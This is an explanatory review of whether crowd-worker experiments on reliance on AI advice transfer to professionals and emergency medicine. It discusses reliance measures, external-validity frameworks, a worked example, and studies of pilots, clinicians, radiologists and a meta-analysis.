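# Do online studies of reliance on AI advice hold for professionals and for emergency medicine?

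## The question, the measures and the argument for transfer

Professionals now get advice from software built on artificial intelligence (AI). The software can suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, for example, or help a judge decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The professional still makes the final decision. Because the software is sometimes wrong, good decisions depend partly on people following its advice only when they should. Some researchers in human-computer interaction study when people accept or reject AI advice, and which ways of presenting it help them tell good advice from bad.

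Most participants in these experiments are *crowd workers*, whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk to do short tasks with little at stake. Few are doctors or judges. Yet researchers often have much more serious uses in mind. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) begins with doctors in emergency rooms, who must be both quick and right, but reports experiments in which members of the public prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Whether such findings hold for trained professionals, and above all for clinicians who treat emergencies, is a question about human behaviour, separate from how accurate medical AI is.

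### How an online study works

The first of the two experiments by Swaroop and colleagues follows the usual steps. The researchers recruited 207 English speakers in the United States through Prolific. Each participant accepted a consent form, answered survey questions on background and personality, read the instructions and then had to solve three practice puzzles. Those who failed got feedback and a second set. Forty-four people failed again and left with $2. The others worked through four five-minute blocks, in which they chose medicines for a series of sick aliens by matching each alien's symptoms to a list of rules on the screen.

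The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle (*AI-before*). The second answered alone, then saw the recommendation and could change its answer (*AI-after*). The third got a random mixture of the two, and a smaller fourth group worked without advice. Everyone who finished received $7 for a median of 38 minutes' work, or about $11 an hour, and the best performer in each group earned another $3. The researchers removed four people who had answered suspiciously fast or stalled on one question, which left 159.

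The AI's mistakes were deliberate. For each puzzle, the AI had a 60% chance of recommending the best medicine, a 20% chance of recommending an acceptable but second-best one, and a 20% chance of recommending a wrong one. The first two recommendations were always the best medicine, because earlier work had found that early errors can make people distrust an AI for the rest of a session.

Other studies use the same basic procedure with a different task. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants gave consent, took a tutorial and a quiz, did three training tasks with feedback, made 50 predictions with AI advice and filled in a questionnaire. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the last sentence of a review, the researchers hid an instruction to select a particular answer, to catch anyone clicking without reading.

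Researchers work this way because it is inexpensive, allows large samples and gives them control, which matters as much as cost. At the rates above, the alien experiment cost roughly $1,200 in payments to participants. The follow-up experiment compared eight groups and kept 316 people, more than any one emergency department could spare. Swaroop and colleagues chose an invented task because it let them set the exact difficulty of each puzzle, quality of the advice and form of the time pressure. Researchers could not ethically give doctors wrong advice in one out of five cases with real patients to test whether they notice.

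### Who takes part

In their April review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched two large databases for experiments published since 2018 that measured *appropriate reliance*, the ability to tell right AI advice from wrong and to act on the difference. They kept 22 papers from 729 search results. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay users or crowd workers. The average study had about 309 participants. About half of the papers listed the use of lay people, or of tasks far from their expertise, as a limitation. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of building one.

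The 22 papers come mainly from conferences and journals on human-computer interaction, and the search used that field's terms. It could easily miss an experiment on clinicians that a medical journal published using different terms. A 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues on clinical decision aids is in the review's bibliography but not among the 22. The count therefore covers research that develops and tests ways of presenting AI advice, not everything known about doctors and AI.

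Task labels can also make this literature look more medical than it is. Raees and Papangelis's list of tasks includes the alien puzzles twice, as drug prescription under critical domains and as logic puzzles under leisure.

Swaroop and colleagues acknowledged that their participants differed from the doctors their paper began with. They wrote that their task, which involved puzzles, was not critical, unlike emergency room work. In the limitations section, they added that experts may well behave much as crowd workers do, as Gaube and colleagues had suggested, but that nobody knew whether this would hold under time pressure.

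### Trust, reliance and how to count them

Testing whether behaviour carries over from one group to another requires a measure of it, and the field has several. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from *reliance*, which concerns whether people act on that party's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance from decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more willingness to rely on an AI did follow it more often, but their questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A survey in which physicians say they are sceptical of AI is therefore weak evidence of what they will do when they receive a recommendation from it.

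*Over-reliance* is following wrong AI advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice when one's own answer is wrong. A common explanation for over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough.

Counting these errors is harder than defining them, because agreement proves little. A person who gives the same answer as the AI may have reached it alone. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, therefore looked only at cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They took up two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had introduced in 2023, and which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out case by case:

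- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR).** Take all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right. RAIR is the share of them in which the person ended up right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR).** Take all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong. RSR is the share of them in which the person stayed right.

Someone who starts out wrong on 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the right answer on 13 of them, has a RAIR of 0.65. A person with perfect judgement about when to take advice would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. A person who always follows the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never follows it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

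Both measures need a record of the participant's first answer, which only the AI-after arrangement provides. This is one reason the arrangement is so common. Raees and Papangelis count 20 of the 22 studies as using it or something like it. When people see the advice at the outset, researchers can't tell what they would have answered alone and have to use cruder counts. Swaroop and colleagues, who compared both arrangements, defined over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong or second-best advice in which the participant gave the AI's answer. The review by Raees and Papangelis instead takes the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides it by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Two papers can therefore report "over-reliance" of 10% and 60% even if their participants behaved the same way.

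Some measures of "appropriate reliance" are poor tests of whether people can tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with 240 participants, counts any correct final decision as appropriate reliance. Adding explanations to the advice raised that score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the analysis found no sign that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong. People can score higher on this kind of measure simply by following a mostly accurate AI more often, a habit that would hurt them with a less accurate one.

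### The argument for transfer

*Transfer* means that a finding from one group, task and setting holds in another. Anyone who carries a result about hurried crowd workers over to an emergency department takes four things for granted, usually without stating them:

1. Professionals respond to AI advice as lay people do.
2. The online task calls on the same mental work as the professional one.
3. Time pressure shifts both groups alike.
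4. Higher stakes do not change reliance.

Lay people, or *lay participants*, have no professional training in the task. They may be crowd workers, students or volunteers. A *domain expert* has trained and practises in the task's field. Whether someone counts as an expert depends on the task, so a physician may be an expert in one experiment and close to a lay participant in another.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The one about people is false if training gives professionals the knowledge to check advice, or a pride that makes them ignore it. Swaroop and colleagues raise an objection to the premise about mental work, which is that their own puzzles put everything a participant needed on the screen, whereas many real decisions draw on prior knowledge. Even if experts and novices use advice alike when they have time, they might differ when hurried, since a novice may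 stop checking the advice while an expert falls back on patterns learned over years. The online literature already gives a reason to doubt the premise about stakes, as Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on advice when a right answer is worth much more to them than the effort of finding it.

Stating the premises in this way follows a recommendation from the statistical literature on *external validity*, the extent to which a causal finding holds beyond the experiment that produced it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers list "threats", things that might go wrong in generalizing, but seldom state "licensing assumptions", the conditions that would justify generalizing. They observe that listing threats makes an author look prudent, while stating an assumption explicitly exposes the author to criticism. The limitations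 sections of reliance studies fit this description. A remark that crowd workers may differ from doctors is true and safe to make, but it doesn't help readers decide which findings to use.

Pearl and Bareinboim propose a diagram of causes and effects on which the researcher marks every mechanism that might differ between the people studied and the people of interest. By leaving a mechanism unmarked, the researcher claims that it is the same in both groups. Everything learned from one group carries over to the other if no mechanism is marked, and nothing does if all of them are. Someone who trusts the online results has in effect left four mechanisms unmarked, one for each of the four premises.

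Online researchers can use a second framework to see which of these claims they can test themselves. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, sort concerns about generalizing into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Professionals and crowd workers are different populations. The invented task changes the treatment (the kind of advice and its subject) and the outcome (what counts as a decision). Time pressure and stakes are part of the context.

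Statistical adjustment depends mainly on whether the factor in question varied within the experiment. Egami and Hartman illustrate this with a get-out-the-vote campaign. If researchers run it across a whole state, with both safe and closely fought districts, they can reweight the results to fit another state with a different mix. If they run it in one safe district, they cannot use reweighting to estimate its effect in a close one, because the data include no close districts. Most reliance studies have the same limitation as the single-district experiment. If a sample of 300 crowd workers includes no physicians, giving some workers more weight cannot make the sample resemble the staff of an emergency department.

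Online studies can test some of the four premises better than others. Researchers can easily vary time pressure by showing a timer to half the participants, so they can test the premise about time pressure online for laypeople, though not for professionals. They can hardly vary the stakes when the most anyone can win is a $3 bonus.

### Direction, size and ranking

Whether a finding transfers also depends on how much of it one wants to keep. Egami and Hartman distinguish generalizing the sign of an effect from generalizing its magnitude. For AI advice it helps to separate three cases:

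- **Direction.** Wrong advice makes lay people's decisions worse. Does it make clinicians' decisions worse too?
- **Size.** If wrong advice costs lay people 20 percentage points of accuracy, does it cost clinicians about as much? A hospital weighing the benefits of a system against its harms needs an answer to this.
- **Ranking of designs.** If AI-after produced less over-reliance than AI-before online, will it do so on a ward? Anyone who has to choose an interface depends on this.

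Ranking design A against design B requires knowing only whether the difference between their effects is above or below zero, not how large it is. Even so, the ranking can reverse where the direction of each design's effect is secure.

Claims about the direction of an effect need the weakest assumptions. Egami and Hartman deliberately vary the people, treatments, outcomes or contexts and check whether the effect keeps its sign throughout. If it does, the sign also holds for the target, provided that the effect there lies within the range of the effects already measured. They show how this condition can fail with a laboratory experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear discourages dissent. For safety, the researcher could observe only low-risk acts, such as wearing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan, and answers about hypothetical acts. If the effect on truly dangerous dissent falls outside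 the range of effects in the experiment, any conclusion about it would be extrapolation. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, have since developed a formal framework for accumulating evidence, but no framework can replace observations from a range that nobody has studied.

The same difficulty arises in emergency medicine. If twenty online studies differ in task, participants and timing but agree about the effect of a design, their agreement is some evidence for that effect. But if a mistake costs at most a few dollars in all of them, decisions in which a mistake can kill a patient may well fall outside the range of conditions they tested.

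Size demands more. Pearl and Bareinboim give the simplest recipe in the form of a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, one takes the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and weights them by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

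Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The notation "do(x)" means that the experimenter imposed the treatment, and the asterisk marks the new population. The rates come from the experiment and the weights from the new population. The same idea shows what may happen when experts have the same habits with AI advice as lay people.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a task has two possible answers and an AI is right 75% of the time. Working alone, lay people are right in 55% of cases and experts in 85%. Every case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice are each right or wrong.

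| | Lay people | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Both wrong | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| **Right alone** | **55%** | **85%** |
| **Right with AI advice** | **72%** | **84%** |

The last row comes from a short formula. If people who agree with the AI from the start keep their answer, then

Assisted accuracy = P(both right) + P(person wrong, AI right) × RAIR + P(person right, AI wrong) × RSR

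Suppose that the premise about people is exactly true, and that lay people and experts both have a RAIR of 0.65 and an RSR of 0.65. Lay people's final accuracy is then 0.42 + 0.33 × 0.65 + 0.13 × 0.65, or about 72%. Experts' final accuracy is 0.68 + 0.07 × 0.65 + 0.17 × 0.65, or about 84%. The same behaviour raises lay people's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowers experts' accuracy by a little over one point.

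In a thousand cases, the AI's advice leads lay people to correct about 215 mistakes and give up about 46 right answers. Experts make far fewer mistakes that the AI could correct, so the advice leads them to correct only about 46 and give up about 60 right answers. At the same RAIR, the experts' RSR would have to rise from 0.65 to about 0.73 for the corrected mistakes to equal the lost right answers. An online study that found a large benefit from AI advice could therefore be right about how people behave but still be a poor guide to how much a hospital would benefit.

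Neither group in the example achieves *complementarity*, in which the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Lay people, at 72% with the AI, would do better to let it decide, and experts, at 84% with it, would do better on their own. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, describes complementarity as depending on the relationship between RAIR and RSR and on the existence of cases in which the AI outperforms the person. With the cells in this example, both groups would just achieve complementarity if RAIR and RSR both rose to about 0.72.

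In the example, the definition of over-reliance also determines which group appears to over-rely more. Swaroop and colleagues count how often people end up with the AI's answer when the AI is wrong. By that measure, lay people over-rely in 66% of such cases and experts in 56%. The formula of Raees and Papangelis, which divides by all initial disagreements, gives 10% for lay people and 25% for experts. Yet both groups in the example treat conflicting advice identically. When a study compares professionals with lay people using a single over-reliance figure, the result may therefore depend on the definition it uses.

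The ranking of designs can also reverse between lay people and experts. Suppose design A makes people readier to switch, with a RAIR of 0.80 and an RSR of 0.50, while design B makes them more stubborn, with a RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.80. Lay people are more accurate with A (75% against 69%), while experts are more accurate with B (85% against 82%). The groups differ only in the size of the cells, since lay people have more mistakes to correct than right answers to protect, and experts have the opposite.

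Some designs have such a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that listed the features behind the AI's advice, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. The intervals around both estimates are wide, and the one for the loss in RSR runs from about 1% to 25%. The higher RAIR appeared weakly among participants of high ability and did not appear among those of low ability, so skill may affect how people respond to a design as well as what they have to gain from it.

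That hint bears on the example's one assumption, that RAIR and RSR stay the same from one group to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim warn against assuming that rates of this kind stay fixed. They imagine researchers who record language proficiency instead of age. New Yorkers and Angelenos with the same proficiency may be of quite different ages, and if age governs the response to treatment, the rates will not match. The "person wrong, AI right" cell may also group together people who differ in ways that affect the rates. Lay people fall into it on ordinary cases that they lack the knowledge to solve, while experts fall into it mostly on odd or misleading cases, where they may hold a firm and mistaken view. There is no reason why experts should give up such a view at the same rate as someone who was guessing. Giving both groups the same cases with the same advice would show whether their rates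 differ.

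## Studies that compare lay people with professionals

To test the premise that professionals respond to AI advice as lay people do, researchers can give both groups the same cases with the same advice and compare their responses. Few of the best-known studies follow this design in full. Some tested only one group, one gave the two groups different tasks, and another compared two kinds of doctor.

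### Pilots and national security staff

Psychologists studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits long before AI advice became common. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simple flight simulation with gauges to monitor. Some also had an automated aid that announced events needing a response and recommended what to do. The aid was nearly always right, but only the gauges were completely reliable.

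On the few occasions when the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students also followed about 65% of the aid's recommendations that conflicted with the gauges.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation's failures, although their displays showed the correct readings. When a false engine fire warning appeared, they shut the engine down even though its other readings were normal. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

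Both students and pilots showed automation bias, so training and flying hours did not eliminate it. The students missed 41% of unannounced events and the pilots about 55%, but the two groups faced different failures in different simulators, and the pilots had a whole cockpit to manage. We therefore cannot tell from these figures how prone pilots are to the bias compared with students.

Professionals can also err in the opposite direction. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, compared 70 national security professionals with about 300 online participants on forecasting questions. Each person gave a numerical estimate, saw advice that the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured reliance by the *weight of advice*:

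Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight measures how far someone moves from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and ends at 50 has a weight of 0.5. The lay participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals discounted advice whether or not they thought it came from an algorithm, which made their forecasts less accurate.

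Familiarity may explain why the pilots relied on automation and the security staff did not. The pilots' automation was part of their normal equipment and rarely failed, while the security staff were given an unfamiliar algorithm that seemed to compete with them at their own job. If so, "professionals" is too broad a category for predicting reliance, and a hospital would need to know whether its doctors see an AI system as a tool or a rival. The studies also tested different errors. The cockpit studies tested whether people followed automation when it was wrong, while Logg and colleagues mostly measured how much people lost by ignoring useful advice.

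### Clinicians and non-experts on the same task

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on mental health emergencies, comes closest to the ideal design. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians by emailing staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through Facebook, Reddit and university email lists. The non-experts were not crowd workers in the usual sense, because no paid platform supplied them. Open recruitment led to many duplicate responses, and the researchers discarded 2,347 from non-experts and 15 from clinicians.

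Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police in each case. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each participant, the researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

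One group in each population decided without AI. The other four groups saw advice from a language model, GPT-2, in a two-by-two design:

- **Biased or unbiased.** The researchers trained one version of the model to recommend the police far more often for African-American or Muslim men. The other version treated the groups alike.
- **Order or flag.** The advice was either an order, which told the participant to call for police or medical help, or a flag, which only marked a call for risk of violence. The absence of a flag corresponded to an order to send medical help.

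Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups did so when they received orders from a biased model. With those orders, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and non-experts' odds were 1.55 times as high (1.13 to 2.11). The disparity disappeared in both groups when the same model gave flags instead of orders.

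Adam and colleagues concluded that "clinicians were influenced by biased models as much as non-experts were". Their analysis doesn't establish this, because they fitted separate statistical models to the two groups and did not test the difference between them. The published figures allow a rough test. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the odds ratio for calling the police when the AI advised it. The last column gives the clinicians' ratio divided by the non-experts', with an interval calculated from the published intervals.

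| AI advice | Clinicians | Non-experts | Clinicians ÷ non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, unbiased AI | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 0.95 (0.53–1.71) |
| Order, biased AI | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.74 (0.42–1.31) |
| Flag, unbiased AI | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 1.33 (0.76–2.34) |
| Flag, biased AI | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) | 0.88 (0.50–1.54) |

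The calculation uses logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. For orders from the biased AI, the clinicians' interval implies a standard error of about 0.23, and the non-experts' interval implies about 0.18. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.29. The logarithm of 0.74 is −0.30. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives an interval of 0.42 to 1.31.

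That interval includes 1, so the difference between the populations is not statistically significant. It also includes some very large differences. Suppose non-experts call the police in 30% of cases when the AI advises medical help. An odds ratio of 3.82 would raise that to 62% when the AI orders them to call. If clinicians started from the same 30%, their rate after the order could be anywhere from about 41% to 68% within the interval. At 41%, the order would have raised the clinicians' rate by roughly a third as much as the non-experts'.

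A study that finds no difference between two groups has therefore not shown that they are alike. To show that, researchers have to state beforehand how large a difference they would consider negligible, and then find an interval that lies wholly within that margin. Drug regulators, for instance, commonly require the absorption of a generic medicine to lie within 0.80 to 1.25 times that of the original. To meet that standard, the interval for the biased orders would have to be about 2.6 times narrower on the logarithmic scale, even if the estimated ratio were exactly 1. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so the group that saw biased orders would have needed more than six times as many people, or roughly 600 clinicians and 680 non-experts instead of 90 and 103.

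The experiment also gives no good evidence that clinicians and non-experts differ in how much they follow the unbiased model's flags. Clinicians followed them to a statistically significant degree and non-experts did not, which Adam and colleagues suggest may reflect clinicians' greater familiarity with decision-support tools. But the ratio between the two groups' effects is 1.33, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.34, which includes 1 (no difference).

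The study is much more informative about which form of advice influences people more. When the model was biased, an order had about 3.2 times the effect of a flag on clinicians' odds of calling the police (interval 1.8 to 6.0) and about 3.9 times the effect on non-experts' odds (2.3 to 6.4). These are again rough calculations from the published intervals, but both ranges are well above 1, the value that would mean equal effects. Someone who had tested the two forms of advice only on the non-experts, who came from Reddit, would have made the right choice for clinicians too.

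This comparison is a weaker test of expertise if the clinicians were not experts in the decision they were asked to make. Adam and colleagues concede that the decision was not strictly medical, although they compare it to choices clinicians make about restraints or armed guards for patients who may be violent. Surgeons and radiologists may seldom make such choices. The clinicians might have resisted bad advice better on a question from their own field.

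The experiment also measured *adherence*, which is how much people's choices change when the AI's advice changes. It did not record people's answers before they saw the advice, so neither RAIR nor RSR can be calculated. The summaries had no agreed right answer, so errors can't be counted either. Two groups with the same adherence could differ in how often they follow the AI when it is right.

### When low accuracy looks like deference

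*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite, that clinicians resist bad advice and lay people don't. The details here come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the skin disease study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The study had two experiments. In one, 623 members of the public, recruited through Prolific and Facebook groups, looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. In the other, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of rashes and other conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses, with a list of 445 diseases to help them complete the names. The AI was right on an average of about 9.5 of the 12.

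Participants saw the AI's answer in one of four forms. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also got a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. A language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations, and the researchers instructed it to justify their system's diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

Advice raised the public's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations had the largest effects, raising accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. The prediction alone raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6 points, respectively. The physicians' accuracy, counting only their first-choice diagnosis, rose by 21.5 points from 11.5%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever form the advice took.

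Xuhai Xu, the lead author, told MIT's news service that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Xu believes this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

The experiments don't establish this account, though it is plausible and, if true, would make it harder to apply online results to clinicians. The two groups did different tasks, and Xu and colleagues call the two experiments "not directly comparable". The lay people chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The physicians answered an open question about dozens of diseases and were correct about one time in nine.

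The physicians' low initial accuracy seriously weakens the claim that they resisted the AI's errors. Wrong advice can reduce accuracy only on cases that people would otherwise have got right. The public started near 70%, so their accuracy had plenty of room to fall. The physicians' accuracy could have fallen by at most about 11.5 points, even if they had copied every wrong diagnosis. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI also followed bad advice, but this doesn't change accuracy because both answers are wrong.

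The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong recommendations between them. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have been right on their own in about 44 of those cases, or around 11 for each of the four forms of advice. Roughly half of the physicians saw the AI's answer first and gave no unaided answer, so the physicians' RSR would rest on only a couple of dozen cases. A better test could use the free-text answers to count how often a physician's diagnosis changed to the AI's wrong one.

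Xu and colleagues knew that task difficulty might explain their result, and they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed a participant as "deferential" if the person got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. The share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

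The comparison uses the same task for both groups, but the label "deferential" does not distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. Suppose a physician sees two or three wrong recommendations, ignores the AI, and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each image. This physician would get all of those cases wrong about three-quarters of the time and be labelled deferential. A member of the public who ignored the AI on the melanoma task would be labelled deferential only about 9% of the time. If medical students know less dermatology than practising physicians, more of them will be labelled deferential even if both groups treat the AI the same way.

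The measure also weakens another of the study's conclusions. Members of the public classed as deferential had been less accurate on their own than the others (65.8% against 72.5%), and Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but the measure itself makes less skilled people more likely to be classed as deferential.

The most troubling result for anyone choosing an interface is that the ranking of designs may reverse between the public and physicians. Of the four forms, written explanations helped the public most and physicians least. They raised physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the bare prediction. But the interval for that 8.1-point gap runs from 20.7 points worse with explanations to 4.4 points better, and the public's overall advantage from explanations over the bare prediction was not statistically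 significant. These results don't show that the rankings really differ, but they are a reason to test explanations on clinicians before relying on an online ranking.

The two groups looked more alike in their response to the order of advice. Whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. For the public, the interval for the effect of seeing the AI's answer first is narrow, from about 1.7 points worse to 2.6 points better. For the physicians, it runs from 9.1 points worse to 5.0 points better, so the order could still have an important effect on their accuracy.

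### Radiologists and other physicians

Swaroop and colleagues suggested that experts may behave much as crowd workers do, and cited *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which included no crowd workers. *Do as AI say* compared 138 radiologists, who specialise in reading medical images, with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Forty-seven of the 127 worked in emergency medicine.

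Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each accompanied by a short description of the patient and diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Both groups were far more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, radiologists by 40.1% and the other physicians by 37.5%. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but this scepticism had no detectable effect on their decisions, which is a further reason to measure reliance separately from trust.

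Individual physicians varied widely around these averages. When the advice was wrong, 41.7% of the internal and emergency physicians got both diagnoses wrong, compared with 27.5% of the radiologists. The difference is about 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 26 based on a simple calculation from the group sizes. Another 28.3% of the radiologists and 17.3% of the other physicians rejected all the inaccurate advice they received.

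Expertise in the task therefore seems to offer some protection, though far from complete. The size of the benefit is uncertain because no group diagnosed the X-rays without advice. Without that comparison, a physician who would have missed a collapsed lung anyway looks just as susceptible as one who gave up a correct diagnosis because of the advice. Radiologists presumably miss fewer collapsed lungs on their own, which may explain part of their apparent resistance to wrong advice.

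The X-ray experiment is at best indirect support for the premise that professionals follow bad advice as much as lay people do. Like the cockpit studies, it shows that highly trained people can follow bad advice, but its less expert group consisted of doctors, so it offers no comparison with lay people. Adam and colleagues cite it as evidence that experts make errors at similar rates to "non-experts", then use the same word for their own participants from social media, which helps to blur the difference between less expert doctors and lay people.

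Gaube and colleagues ran a second experiment, *Non-Task Expert Physicians Benefit from Correct Explainable AI Advice When Reviewing X-Rays* (2023), in which all the advice was correct. They varied whether the advice came with marks on the X-ray showing where to look, and again whether it appeared to come from an AI or a human. Physicians were most accurate when the advice came with marks and appeared to come from an AI, and those who were not radiologists gained considerably more from this advice than the radiologists did. Physicians rated AI advice higher in quality than human advice, whereas the radiologists in the earlier experiment had done the reverse. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment could not measure over-reliance. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, the less expert group would also gain more even if both groups treated advice alike.

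### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Pooling many studies might help with these small samples and mismatched tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Participants included doctors, students and crowd workers.

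The outcome was Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the spread among participants. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. They did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no complementarity on average.

Vaccaro and colleagues then tested which features of an experiment were associated with better or worse results. The type of participant was not a significant factor. They concluded that participant type, the presence of explanations and the display of the AI's confidence were among the factors that "do not impact the effectiveness of human-AI collaboration", and suggested that researchers might pay less attention to all three.

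That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason as in the hotline experiment. Here the uncertainty comes mainly from variation between experiments, which differed in their tasks, AI systems, interfaces and much else. For the comparison with the better of human or AI, sampling error (chance differences in who took part) accounted for only an estimated 2.3% of the variation in results (I² = 97.7%).

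I² is a proportion and does not say how far apart the results were. The overall average gives a rough idea. It has a standard error of about 0.08, which with 106 experiments implies a spread of about 0.8 between one experiment and another. Now suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 106 had tested professionals. The standard error of the difference between those 20 and the other 86 would be

0.8 × √(1/20 + 1/86) ≈ 0.20

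The 95% interval would then extend about 0.4 on either side of the estimated difference. Even if professionals did better or worse with AI than lay people by more than the average loss of 0.23, the analysis could easily fail to detect the difference.

More experiments would narrow the interval, but comparisons between studies would still confuse the type of person with the type of task, because researchers don't assign tasks to professionals and lay people at random. They give doctors X-rays and crowd workers hotel reviews. If professionals were better at judging advice but usually got harder cases, the two effects could cancel and leave no difference by participant type. The outcome also only indirectly reflects how people treat advice, which is what the premise concerns. As the earlier worked example showed, two groups that treat advice the same way can gain very different amounts from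 the same AI.

By contrast, the benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 on average (interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

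If they are right, the worked example's assumption of fixed habits is wrong in an important way. The experts in the example lost a little accuracy by using an AI that was less accurate than they were. In the experiments where people were better than the AI, using it usually made them more accurate. Their RAIR or RSR must therefore have been higher than the example's 0.65, unless their errors overlapped with the AI's much less than in the example.

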